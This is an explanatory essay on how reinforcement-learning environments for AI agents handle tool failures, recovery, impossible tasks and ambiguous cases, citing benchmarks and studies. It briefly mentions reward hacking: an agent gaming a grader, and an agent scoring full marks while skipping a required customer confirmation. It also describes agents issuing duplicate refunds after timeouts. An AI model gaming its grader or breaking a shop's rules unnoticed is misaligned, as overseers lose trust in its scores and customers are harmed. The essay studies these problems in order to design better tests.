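# Failure, recovery and ambiguous cases in reinforcement-learning environments for AI agents

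## What an RL environment is, and what a clean success path leaves out

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely in later attempts. AI companies first applied the current form of RL to language models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and have since extended it to office work such as updating customer records or answering support tickets. For this work the models act as agents, which means they pursue a goal over many steps by calling software tools.

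An agent that practises on real customers can lose real money, so some companies now build simulated workplaces. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, describes one that pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations where AI laboratories train and test agents. Many tasks in simulated workplaces have a clear request, working tools and one correct result. How much of the mess of an ordinary office they should also include is an open question.

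### One refund, from request to score

In an invented example, a customer writes to an online shop to ask for a refund on a pair of headphones. Her order contains one pair, which arrived nine days ago, and the shop accepts returns for thirty days. The agent finds the order, tells her what it is about to do, gets her agreement, and calls the refund tool. The tool returns a success message, and the shop's database now shows one refund of $80 to the card she paid with.

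The *RL environment* is the simulated shop, which consists of the order database, the tools that read and change it, and the customer, usually played by another language model. A *task* consists of a starting state of that database, an instruction, and a *grader*, which is the program, model or person that scores an attempt. Here the grader is a program that compares the final database with the one a correct refund would leave. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the customer's first message to the agent's last. The *policy* is the agent's learned way of choosing its next action, not the shop's returns policy, which is called "the shop's rules" from here on. Usage of these terms varies. For instance, Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, counts the tasks and the grader as parts of the environment.

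The headphones case follows the pattern of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known public test built around an invented shop and an invented airline. The retail half has 115 tasks over a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The reward is 1 if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. This check is quick and leaves little room for dispute, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss misconduct. For example, an agent that issues the return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's rules and may still score 1.

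Other graders check more than the database. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated computer-parts retailer made by Surge AI, a company that sells environments. Experts write a list of criteria for each task, and a language model judges the agent's final response against them. The reward in training is the share of criteria met.

In the headphones task as described above, the agent can go straight from request to refund. A *clean success path* is a route like this, where the request is clear, every tool works and nothing has to be repaired.

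### Three uses of the same task

Laboratories can use the refund task to train an agent by RL, using the scores to update the model, or to benchmark an agent, using the scores only to rank it. They can also use the task to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which they keep the rollouts that succeeded and train a model to imitate them.

Mehta and colleagues did the first two with one environment. They split its tasks at random, trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 of them and tested it on 150 others. The share of test tasks it passed rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Imitation needs only one good rollout to learn from, whereas RL needs several rollouts of the same task whose scores differ. This requirement affects which tasks people build.

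### Group-relative training

A widely used RL method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the current policy produces a group of rollouts: 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 per task in the work of Mehta and colleagues. The grader scores each one. The procedure then computes the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the group's rewards, and assigns every rollout an *advantage*:

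advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, it adjusts the model to make actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and actions in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. In the basic version, all steps of a rollout share the same advantage, so training discourages a sensible database lookup in a failed rollout along with the rollout's other actions.

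Suppose one of eight rollouts of a task succeeds, with success scored 1 and failure 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With four successes, the advantages are +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. With eight failures, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so each advantage is zero divided by zero. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, standard implementations then set all the advantages to zero, and the group contributes no reward-driven learning signal. The same happens with eight successes.

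A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model's update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes this property of the formula. If an agent solves a task with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 2%, that is 15% for a group of 8, 28% for 16 and 73% for 64. Larger groups take more compute but make a success on hard tasks more likely, unless the success rate is exactly zero.

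The signal from the whole group is strongest at intermediate success rates. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives, for a simplified version of the method with pass/fail rewards, that the update is largest at a success rate of 50%. This is consistent with the worked example, where the positive advantages in a group of eight add up to 2.65 with one success and to 4 with four.

Uniform groups are common. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that up to 80% of the prompts in their tool-calling runs yielded no learning signal, even though they had already filtered one of their two training sets to remove items that were too easy or too hard. They temporarily skip a task once the model has solved it in every rollout. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes systems that run the rollouts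 and then discard every group with uniform rewards, including those where every rollout failed, and others that periodically prune "trivial and intractable prompts" from the training set.

Whether the signal is lost, however, depends on the grader. When the reward is the share of criteria met, as in CoreCraft, sixteen rollouts can all fail the task and still have scores that differ enough for the model to learn from them.

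### What the trade calls a good task

The fullest account of what buyers want comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered views for its newsletter from 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI companies and the leading laboratories, nine in calls and nine in writing. The sample is small, the quotations are anonymous and many of the speakers sell what they describe, so the account is better evidence of what the industry prefers than of what makes agents good.

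The interviewees put resistance to *reward hacking* first, meaning that an agent must not be able to earn a high score by gaming the grader instead of doing the work. Several also wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, which is roughly in line with the arithmetic above. One founder was wary of tasks that no rollout solves, because they may be infeasible, and would accept one only if a second annotator had solved it blind. One interviewee, however, favoured a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, reasoning that the 0% tasks become learnable as the model improves. This person would consider discarding a task once its pass rate reached about 70%.

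Sellers have a similar rule of thumb. In a later talk, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the large training-data vendor Mercor, describes the ideal task as one that the model fails on a single try but gets right once or twice in sixteen. He calls it "sort of hopeless" that the model will learn from the rollouts if all sixteen are wrong. The same task can be ideal for one model and useless for another, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes calibrating difficulty "for a particular model".

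Cost is also a reason to avoid tasks on which every attempt scores zero. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare, while Foody gives a range of $50 to $10,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, another company in the field, that computing costs around $2,400 per task during RL training.

Together, these preferences favour solvable tasks with one checkable result. A single correct database state gives an agent few ways to game the task and a grader few chances to make a mistake. A minimum pass rate removes any task on which the grader never records a success. A task made impossible on purpose and one made impossible by a bug both show 0 out of 128, so the pass rate alone cannot distinguish them. A blind solve can show that a task is merely difficult, but it cannot vindicate an impossible task,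 because no one can solve it. A builder could avoid this problem by writing a grader that rewards the agent for recognising that the task cannot be done. The screening rules allow such a grader but do not prompt builders to write one.

Researchers who build tests have made similar choices. Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran an agent on each customer script, read the result and revised the script until they were certain that "no ambiguities exist". They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task with a low success rate. If two outcomes had been acceptable, they could not have learned anything about the agent from a mismatch with the expected database. Researchers who study failure have taken similar care. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), they built a benchmark of unreliable tools and revised or removed ambiguous instructions, multiple plausible answers and unrecoverable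 failures. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) restricts its experiments to environments whose tasks were verified or otherwise guaranteed to be solvable, so that a failure would mostly reflect the agent and the difficulty of the task.

Not everything on the market is clean. *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a catalogue from the data company Scale, lists one set that trains agents to ask a clarifying question before acting and another that tests whether they can recover from errors. CoreCraft contains conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and search results that stop at a limit with no notice that more exist. Barber and Denain give no figure for the share of tasks that are clean, so the pressure towards clean tasks is better documented than how common they are.

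### Five kinds of case

Five changes to the headphones task take the agent off the clean path.

In a *tool failure*, the agent calls the refund tool correctly, but the tool times out or returns an error. Worse, the tool may return an ordinary-looking confirmation when no refund exists. A result that looks normal but is stale, partial or wrong is a *silent corruption*. An *injected failure* is a fault that the builder adds on purpose and records. *DuMateBench* (2026) lists several recent benchmarks that inject failures. One includes unpredictable API failures, and another includes both visible errors and silently degraded data.

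*The agent's own mistake.* All the tools work, but the agent refunds the order of another customer with the same surname. The database is now wrong, and to finish the task the agent must notice its error, reverse it if the tools allow, and then make the refund the customer asked for. Agents also make mistakes like this by accident on clean tasks, but a clean set has no tasks that call for repair. The usual measure is the *recovery rate*, the share of rollouts with at least one error that still succeed.

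*The impossible task.* The customer wants a refund for headphones that arrived ninety days ago, but the shop's rules allow refunds only within thirty days. An *impossible task* is one that no permitted sequence of actions can complete. The refund tool might well process this refund if the agent called it, but the rules don't permit that. *Correct stopping* means ending such a task by saying it can't be done or by escalating, without claiming success. Under the retail rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, the agent must deny a request that is against the rules, and must transfer the customer to a human if and only if the request lies outside the scope of its actions.

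An *underspecified request* leaves out information that the agent needs and could get by asking or looking it up. Suppose the customer has bought two pairs of headphones in the past month and writes only that she wants a refund for "the headphones". If the order history marks one pair as already returned, the agent can tell which pair she means, and asking would waste her time. If neither pair is marked as returned, the agent has to ask.

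In a *genuinely ambiguous case*, competent judges disagree even when they have all the available information. Suppose the shop refuses returns that show "more than ordinary use", and the ear pads are slightly worn. The agent has photographs, the full order history and a customer who answers every question truthfully. Two experienced support managers review the same file, and one would give a refund while the other would not. The agent has nothing left to ask, and a grader that accepts only one database state would mark one manager's decision as wrong.

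All five differ from a *broken environment*, which has unintended faults that make its scores wrong, such as a grader that expects the refund on a card the customer never used. Broken environments can look like deliberately difficult ones from the outside, and training on them does its own harm.

Lee argues firmly that task sets need such cases. Training only on tasks with known answers, he writes, produces an agent that has "never learned to reason under ambiguity", and training only in clean, deterministic environments produces one that fails in real use. He offers this as a design principle and reports no experiment of his own to support it. Careful designers had reasons to clean their tasks, since every departure from one checkable result makes a score harder to interpret, and some departures provide no training signal. The dispute is over whether training or testing agents on these five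 kinds of case makes them better, which of the five kinds do so, and how a grader should score an attempt when the right ending is something other than a refund in the database.

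## What an agent cannot learn from clean tasks alone

The most precise argument against training only on clean success paths comes from imitation learning and predates language-model agents. In imitation learning, a learner trains on recordings of an expert to choose the action the expert took in each situation. Experts rarely get into trouble, so their recordings rarely show how to get out of it. When the learner makes a mistake, it can land in a situation the recordings do not cover, where it is more likely to make another.

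### How one mistake leads to more

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, and that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. In the situations the expert meets, the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε. Then

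J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Roughly, the learner has T chances to make an error, and an error can spoil up to T steps. The bound is tight, so on some problems the extra loss does grow as T².

For example, suppose an agent that has learned by copying flawless refunds makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and never recovers, so that every step from the first mistake onwards is wasted. It wastes about 2 steps on average on a 20-step task and about 7.2 on a 40-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wasted steps. The formula's upper limits for the two tasks are 4 and 16. This example is deliberately a bad case, and a language model that already knows how to look up an order again after a failed lookup will do better.

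### Corrections in the places the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first learner trains on the expert's runs. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new learner trains on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert may also take some of the actions, because a poor learner reaches situations that a better one would never reach.

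The main part of the bound is now

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can undo any mistake with two extra steps, u is 2. At an error rate of 1%, the extra cost is then at most 0.4 on the 20-step task and 0.8 on the 40-step task. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant, and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly with u times T.

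The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because the learner may find messy situations harder to imitate than clean ones, which would raise ε. The bound also depends on mistakes being repairable. If the shop can't recover money sent to the wrong customer, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation.

Language-model agents drift from their teachers. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with models that had learned to fix software bugs by imitating it. They represented the history of each attempt as a vector and measured the distance between student and teacher at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept climbing.

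In some attempts, the student began and the expert took over at a random point in the first 30 turns. The larger student initially solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public test built from real software bugs. Training on 3,000 attempts made entirely by the expert raised this to 36.0%. Training on 1,922 attempts, half of them handovers, raised it to 39.0%.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method and collected a teacher's action at every turn. On the same test, minus 34 problems that failed to build, their smaller student scored 27.3%, compared with 22.9% with ordinary imitation, and their larger student scored 29.8%, compared with 23.4%. In both sets of experiments, the awkward situations came from the student's own errors on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. The results therefore support training on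 an agent's own mistakes, which is different from adding faults to its environment.

### The reply from reinforcement learning

An RL agent trains on its own rollouts rather than an expert's, so it meets the consequences of its own mistakes even if every tool works. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order in three of eight rollouts, and in one of the three it notices, reverses the refund and refunds the right order. If the grader accepts the repaired result, group-relative training makes the actions in that rollout more likely, including the repair. As the agent improves, it makes different mistakes, so what it practices changes too. On this view, builders don't need to add problems to the tasks, because the agent's own mistakes already give it practice at recovering.

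This is a good reply to the quadratic bound, which concerns learners that see only the expert's situations. It also implies that clean RL should leave agents less brittle than clean imitation does. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, using 199 single-turn tool-calling tasks. In one set of tests, the researchers intercepted the model's first tool call, returned an error such as a timeout, and scored what the model did next. The table shows the results for one model with 3 billion parameters. The accuracy after a fault was calculated by subtraction from the paper's figures.

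| Training on clean examples | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy after a fault | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Imitation | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 |
| RL | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |

Clean imitation almost destroyed the model's ability to carry on after an error. Clean RL avoided that collapse, but it did not leave the model better at handling faults than it was before training. Accuracy after a fault fell from 37.1% to 32.3%, which may be noise, since the margins of error are about seven points either way. But two other small models show the same pattern. RL raised their clean scores by 13.1 and 11.0 points, while their accuracy after a fault fell from 36.8% to 32.5% and from 34.4% to 33.2%.

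This is an imperfect test of the reply because the RL recipe scored tool calls against a fixed set of examples, so the agent never had to continue from the results of its own errors. The benchmark also counts only a correct retry as success, even after an authorisation error, when it might be better to tell the user about the problem.

Even the strongest version of the reply leaves three gaps: faults the environment never produces, actions it never rewards, and behaviour too rare in rollouts to reinforce.

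### Faults the environment never produces

An agent's rollouts cover only the situations its actions can bring about in the environment. If the environment's refund tool never times out, no agent will encounter a timeout, however poorly it acts or however many rollouts it runs.

Even on clean tasks, an agent gets some practice at recovery from its own errors. If it mistypes an order number, it can learn to read the error message and try again, which partly prepares it for a server failure. But after a typo the agent should change the call, whereas after a refund request times out it should check whether the refund went through and, if not, repeat the call unchanged. Zhou and colleagues examined the 808 cases in which the clean-RL model failed after a fault. In 53% it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly altered arguments, which would be sensible after its own mistake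 but is a poor response to a timeout. In the other 47% it made no further call, and often suggested trying again later.

A clean environment contains even less that resembles silent corruption. If every tool result is true, checking one against another never changes the outcome, so the agent has no reason to learn to cross-check them.

### Actions the environment never pays for

Every task in a clean set can be completed, so a rollout that ends with "I can't do this" scores 0. Whenever another rollout in the group succeeds, training discourages stopping as much as it discourages an error such as refunding the wrong customer. No task in the set teaches the agent when stopping is right.

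Asking a question is a milder case. When the customer's request is clear, asking scores no better than acting at once. The agent may still issue the correct refund and score 1, but the question can lower the score if the environment limits turns or penalises long conversations.

RL can change how often an agent asks clarifying questions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a 560-billion-parameter open model and reports that training it on progressively harder tasks reduced "redundant clarifications". Asking fewer questions is an improvement when the request is clear, but it would hurt the customer who bought two pairs of headphones. Some of Meituan's tasks required clarification, which gave the agent a reason to keep asking that it would not get from clean tasks alone.

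Adding tool faults does not by itself make it worthwhile for an agent to stop. Meituan trained with noisy instructions and unreliable tools, but made sure the noise left every task solvable. This prevents misleading rewards, but it also means that giving up is never the right choice.

Imitation of successes can have a similar effect. Before training, the smaller model in Li and colleagues' experiments submitted a patch for 52.1% of the SWE-bench problems and solved 11.2%. After imitating successful attempts, it submitted a patch for 97.6% and solved 22.9%. The share of problems on which it submitted a wrong patch therefore rose from about 41% to about 75%. When the untrained model submitted nothing, it had usually run out of turns or context rather than made a good judgement not to submit. But the successful attempts it learned from all ended in a submission, so they included no examples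 of when to hold back.

### Behaviour too rare to reinforce

To repair a wrong refund, an agent must notice the error, reverse the payment, and then find and refund the right order. It may be able to do each step but never do them all in sequence. If no rollout contains the full repair, a pass/fail grader rewards none of them.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with a toy problem. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Each problem requires two to four operations in sequence, including both kinds. Qu taught three small language models the operations separately, until they performed each almost perfectly. None of the models then solved any of the 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. After RL with GRPO, two of the models still scored zero.

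The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to an average success rate of 47.6%. Qu found in its training logs that before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to improve the model, so solving no problems in a test set is weak evidence that a model has no successes for RL to reinforce.

A small number of demonstrations changed the outcome for the other two models. After 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on 6.4% of attempts, and RL raised this to 45.2%. After 300 examples, it succeeded on 75.1% before RL and 98.8% after. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar threshold in controlled reasoning tasks, where RL carried a skill into a new context only if the pre-training data had included some of that context, though about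 1% was enough.

These results suggest that a task that rewards repair may be useless to an agent that never attempts one, and that a few examples beforehand could make it useful, so the content of those examples matters. However, digit puzzles differ greatly from customer service, and larger models may attempt a repair without prompting.

### How data preparation can widen the gaps

Before RL, laboratories often train a model on example rollouts so that it starts with reasonable habits. For tool use, Meituan generated synthetic examples across 33 domains and kept only those that reached the target final state. It excluded low-quality turns in these examples, such as failed tool calls, from the *loss* (the quantity that training tries to reduce), but left the failed calls in the text that the model reads.

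Suppose a training example contains a refund call with the wrong order number, an error message, a lookup and a correct call. Training on every call would teach the model to enter the wrong number first. If training excludes the wrong call from the loss but keeps it and the error message in the context, the model learns to recover from the error by doing the lookup and making the correct call.

Meituan says it wants the model to learn only from correct actions, and Lauffer and colleagues' results suggest that its concern about incorrect ones is justified. Their larger model solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified problems when they trained only on the expert's turns in their handover examples, excluding all the student's turns from the loss. It solved 31.8% when they included the student's turns, barely more than the 31.2% it solved before this training. The exclusion made no difference for their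 smaller model. They excluded good student turns along with bad ones, so the experiment does not isolate the harm done by errors.

Filtering by outcome discards attempts in which the agent erred and never recovered, which are poor examples to imitate anyway. Less obviously, it also discards any attempt that ended with the agent honestly reporting that the task couldn't be done, unless the builder has defined stopping as the target for that task. The model then starts RL having seen no examples of stopping and may rarely try it, so there may be little to reinforce even if later tasks reward correct stopping.

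For its coding examples, Meituan went further and removed erroneous actions altogether. This also removes the context that would have shown the model how to recover from a wrong edit. Meituan partly offsets this by keeping long debugging sessions with their earlier steps compressed. How much is lost depends on how many errors and repairs remain after the clean-up.

### What would show the argument wrong

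Researchers could test directly whether clean training makes agents robust to faults they have never met. They would train two copies of a model by RL with the same amount of compute, one in a fault-free environment and one with faults, then test both on the same tasks with and without faults. If the copy trained without faults handled them as well as the other, builders would not need to add faults to their environments.

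In Meituan's own comparison, RL without noise raised the model's score on τ²-Bench from 78.8 to 87.1, and its score on a noisy version of the test from 58.8 to 62.2. On VitaBench, another agent test, the ordinary score rose from 10.0 to 28.6 and the noisy one from 6.3 to 13.3. Clean training therefore helped under noise, which suggests that it teaches something about failure. But the noisy scores rose less than half as much as the ordinary ones, and they rose further when training included noise.

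The best evidence that agents can learn to handle tool faults from clean tasks alone may come from MUA-RL, a family of models trained through multi-turn conversations with simulated users. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the three MUA-RL models lost 20 to 23 points after tool faults, while Qwen3 models of the same sizes lost 25 to 38. The smallest and largest MUA-RL models were also more accurate than their Qwen3 counterparts after a fault, but the middle-sized one was less accurate because it started from a lower clean score. If the tools never failed during MUA-RL's training, these results are a real problem for the argument that clean tasks are not enough.

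Zhou and colleagues also found that training on typos, decoy tools and misleading tool descriptions shrank the performance drop caused by runtime errors from 31.5 points to 23.1, although the training contained no runtime errors. This result is consistent with adding faults to training, but it suggests that builders may not have to reproduce every fault an agent will meet.

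## Tool failures as a test: how they are built and what clean scores hide

Clean tests have the same gap as clean training. If no tool fails during a test, the score doesn't measure how the agent handles failures, which will be common on long tasks even if the tools are good. If a task takes 20 tool calls and each has a 2% chance of a fault, the chance that all 20 work is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about a third of rollouts contain at least one fault.

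Let q be the share of rollouts that contain a fault, c the success rate without faults, and r the recovery rate. Then

overall success = (1 − q) × c + q × r

If two agents both score 90% on clean tasks, but one recovers in 20% of faulty rollouts and the other in 80%, their overall success rates are about 67% and 87%. The weaker agent fails two and a half times as often, which does not show up in their clean scores. On a task with 50 calls, the success rates fall to 45% and 84%.

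To measure r, a tester has to cause the faults, because real ones may be rare and two agents would seldom encounter the same ones.

### Nine ways for a tool to fail

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, built such a test at Amazon. Their program sits between the agent and the tools of an existing benchmark. Each time the agent calls a tool, the program lets the call through unchanged with 60% probability and otherwise produces one of nine failures.

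| Failure | What the agent receives | Does the call run? | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A message that the request timed out after 30 seconds | No | 6% |
| Rate limit | A "too many requests" error | No | 5% |
| Server error | An internal server error | No | 5% |
| Malformed response | Garbled output | No | 4% |
| Authorisation error | A refusal of access | No | 3% |
| Schema drift | An error about an unknown or missing field | No | 3% |
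| Partial data | A normal-looking result with important fields empty | Yes | 5% |
| Stale data | A normal-looking result with an out-of-date status | Yes | 4% |
| Factual error | A normal-looking result with values off by 10–25% | Yes | 5% |

The first six failures are explicit, and the last three are silent corruptions. In the refund example, a stale result might list the headphones as "pending" although they arrived nine days ago, and the agent might then tell the customer she can't return them until they are delivered. To catch the error, the agent would have to notice that the customer says she already has the headphones, or look the order up another way. Stale data seems to be the least tested of the nine failures. Chen and colleagues compared nine earlier benchmarks and training methods, and by their own count none includes it.

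The program adds at most five random faults to a rollout, and at most two in a row on the same tool.

### Telling judgement from luck

Random faults alone are a poor test of judgement because they don't show whether an agent can tell a passing fault from a lasting one. Suppose an order lookup fails at random 40% of the time. An agent that repeats every failed call will succeed within three tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), so it looks robust. Another agent tries twice, concludes that the tool is down and sensibly switches to a second lookup tool. It may score worse if the second tool also fails.

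Chen and colleagues therefore decide before each rollout which kind of recovery it will allow. In the *retry* scenario, every relevant tool stays available. The program adds random faults, but never more than two in a row, so a third call to the same tool always works. In the *switch* scenario, the program blocks one of two tools that lead to the same information, and the block lasts the whole rollout. For example, looking up a product by its ID might always fail, so the agent has to search by name. In the *no-path* scenario, the program blocks every tool that could complete the task, and the agent should escalate.

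An agent that only retries can do well in the retry scenario but will fail the switch scenario, whatever the random draws. One that gives up at the first error will fail both.

The design distinguishes between failure scenarios more finely than the published comparison of models does. The comparison pools the retry and switch scenarios and uses only the original benchmarks' tools, so it shows how far scores fall but not which kind of recovery an agent lacks. It also omits the no-path scenario, because the original graders give no credit for stopping.

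### Seven models with and without faults

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from four families on ten groups of tasks. Nine groups involve customer service for a shop, an airline or a telecoms company, and the tenth tests sequences of tool calls more generally. In 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, the pass rate was lower with faults than without, by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points. In the remaining combination, the model gained 6 points, or three tasks, on a group of 50 airline tasks.

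The table shows two of the retail groups, one from τ²-Bench and one from Retail-3I, a larger extension of it.

| Model | τ²-Bench retail (114 tasks), clean | With faults | Retail-3I general (473 tasks), clean | With faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9% | 56.1% | 71.0% | 61.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.9% | 42.1% | 72.7% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0% | 37.7% | 74.0% | 54.1% |
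| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0% | 21.1% | 70.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.5% | 67.0% | 41.9% |

On the τ²-Bench tasks, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B score about the same when the tools work (60.5% and 57.9%), but GLM-4.7 falls well behind when they fail (29.8% and 42.1%). GLM-4.7's 2.6-point lead with working tools amounts to only three tasks, and Chen and colleagues put the noise in their smallest groups at 5 to 7 points.

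The larger group gives firmer evidence. In that group, the two models both score 72.7% on the clean version but differ by 15 points on the faulty one. All seven models are within 7 points of one another on the clean version, but their scores span 36 points on the faulty one. Qwen3-4B's clean score is less than a point below those of GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B, so someone choosing a model by clean scores would have little reason to avoid it, yet it fails three tasks in four when the tools are unreliable.

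A small loss may reflect a low starting score rather than robustness. Qwen3-4B lost only 1.8 points on the telecoms tasks, but it had passed just 21.1% of them with working tools. A model can also be much more robust on one kind of task than another. MiniMax-M2.5 lost 8.8 points on the τ²-Bench retail tasks and 27 on the general tool-calling tasks.

Qwen3-4B passed 6.2% of tasks under server errors and 12.4% under timeouts, but 28.9% under stale data and 33.8% under factual errors, even though the last two give the agent no warning. A silently corrupted call still runs. If the refund tool pays $80 and reports $70, the database is correct whether or not the agent notices the discrepancy, and a grader that compares databases will mark it correct. The higher pass rates may therefore partly reflect errors that did not affect the score, so they are weak evidence that the model detects silent corruption.

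The size of the losses partly reflects how severe the test is. Chen and colleagues simulated all the failures instead of taking them from records of real incidents, and they deliberately chose a high fault rate. At 40% per call, a rollout with ten calls would avoid a fault less than 1% of the time, so the pass rates with faults almost entirely measure recovery. If each task took 20 calls and only 2% of calls had faults, the formula above suggests that GLM-4.7 would succeed about 63% of the time on the larger retail group and Qwen3-235B about 68%. Even these estimates probably overstate the harm, because about four in five faulty rollouts at that rate contain only one fault, while those in the test often contain several.

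Even infrequent tool failures lowered Qwen3-4B's pass rate on a set of 402 retail tasks. It passed about 64% with working tools, 53.2% when 5% of calls failed, 49.0% when 10% failed and 21.6% when 40% failed.

### Adding noise to existing tests

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that noise changed the ranking of models, including some stronger ones. It tested 24 models with two kinds of noise: confusing user messages, and tool results that were missing, incomplete, wrong or padded with irrelevant material. On τ²-Bench without noise, Qwen3-Max in its thinking mode scored 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.70. With noisy tools, GPT-5.2 scored 0.61, o3 0.57 and Qwen3-Max 0.56. GPT-5.2's new lead is modest given the run-to-run variation of about 0.03, and the experiment used only a quarter of the benchmark's tasks. The loss of Qwen3-Max's 0.17 lead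 over o3 is harder to attribute to chance.

A language model wrote these faults, and Wang and colleagues tuned its instructions to disrupt a strong reference agent as much as possible while leaving each task solvable. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to typical conditions.

Noise of this general kind can take little work to add. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, describe a simulated smartphone built at Meta, with apps for messages, email, calendars and shopping. For the noise setting, they took 160 existing tasks and added random tool failures, changes to the inputs that tools take, and distractions such as spam emails. They did not have to write new answer keys, because the grader checks only actions that change something, such as sending a message. An agent can look things up any number of times, so an extra lookup after an error does not lower its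 score.

However, the same grader still works only if the added faults don't change the correct outcome. Both benchmarks add only faults of this kind, so neither includes one after which the agent should stop.

### A timeout that may have paid the refund

Suppose the agent calls the refund tool and receives a timeout. It can't tell from the timeout whether the refund went through. The request may never have reached the payment service, so the customer is still owed her $80. Or the service may have paid her and only the confirmation was lost, in which case a second call could pay her twice.

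In Chen and colleagues' test, a call that fails explicitly never runs, so repeating it cannot duplicate a refund. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. An agent that repeated every timed-out call could score well on the test and still cost a real shop money by issuing duplicate refunds.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Li, a researcher at Microsoft, simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and kept a ledger of every action that took effect. Some tasks come in two matched versions. The agent receives the same timeout in both, but the action took effect in only one. The grader counts ledger entries, so charging a customer twice is a failure even if the agent later refunds the extra charge. A grader that checked only final balances could miss the double charge.

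The nine models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and others among the strongest available in September 2026, handled the simpler versions well. When a timeout or server error had prevented the action, they completed the task in 99% of rollouts. This suggests that current models have little trouble with a single plain fault on a clearly stated task, and that the large losses in the Amazon test were partly due to its fault rate and weaker models. When the action had happened and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of rollouts, because they usually checked before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. All the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the strongest models did as well as before, but weaker and faster ones made more duplicates.

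In another version, the timed-out request takes effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sends it. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of rollouts. A typical agent made the same check that protected it from a lost confirmation, but found nothing because the first request had not yet taken effect. It then sent the request again, and both went through.

Li proves that no amount of checking can remove the risk of a duplicate refund if the delay has no known limit. An agent that always completes the task when the first request is lost must at some point send a second one. Until then, everything it has seen is also consistent with the first request being slow. If the delay is long enough, the agent will therefore also send a second request when the first is only slow, and the customer will get two refunds.

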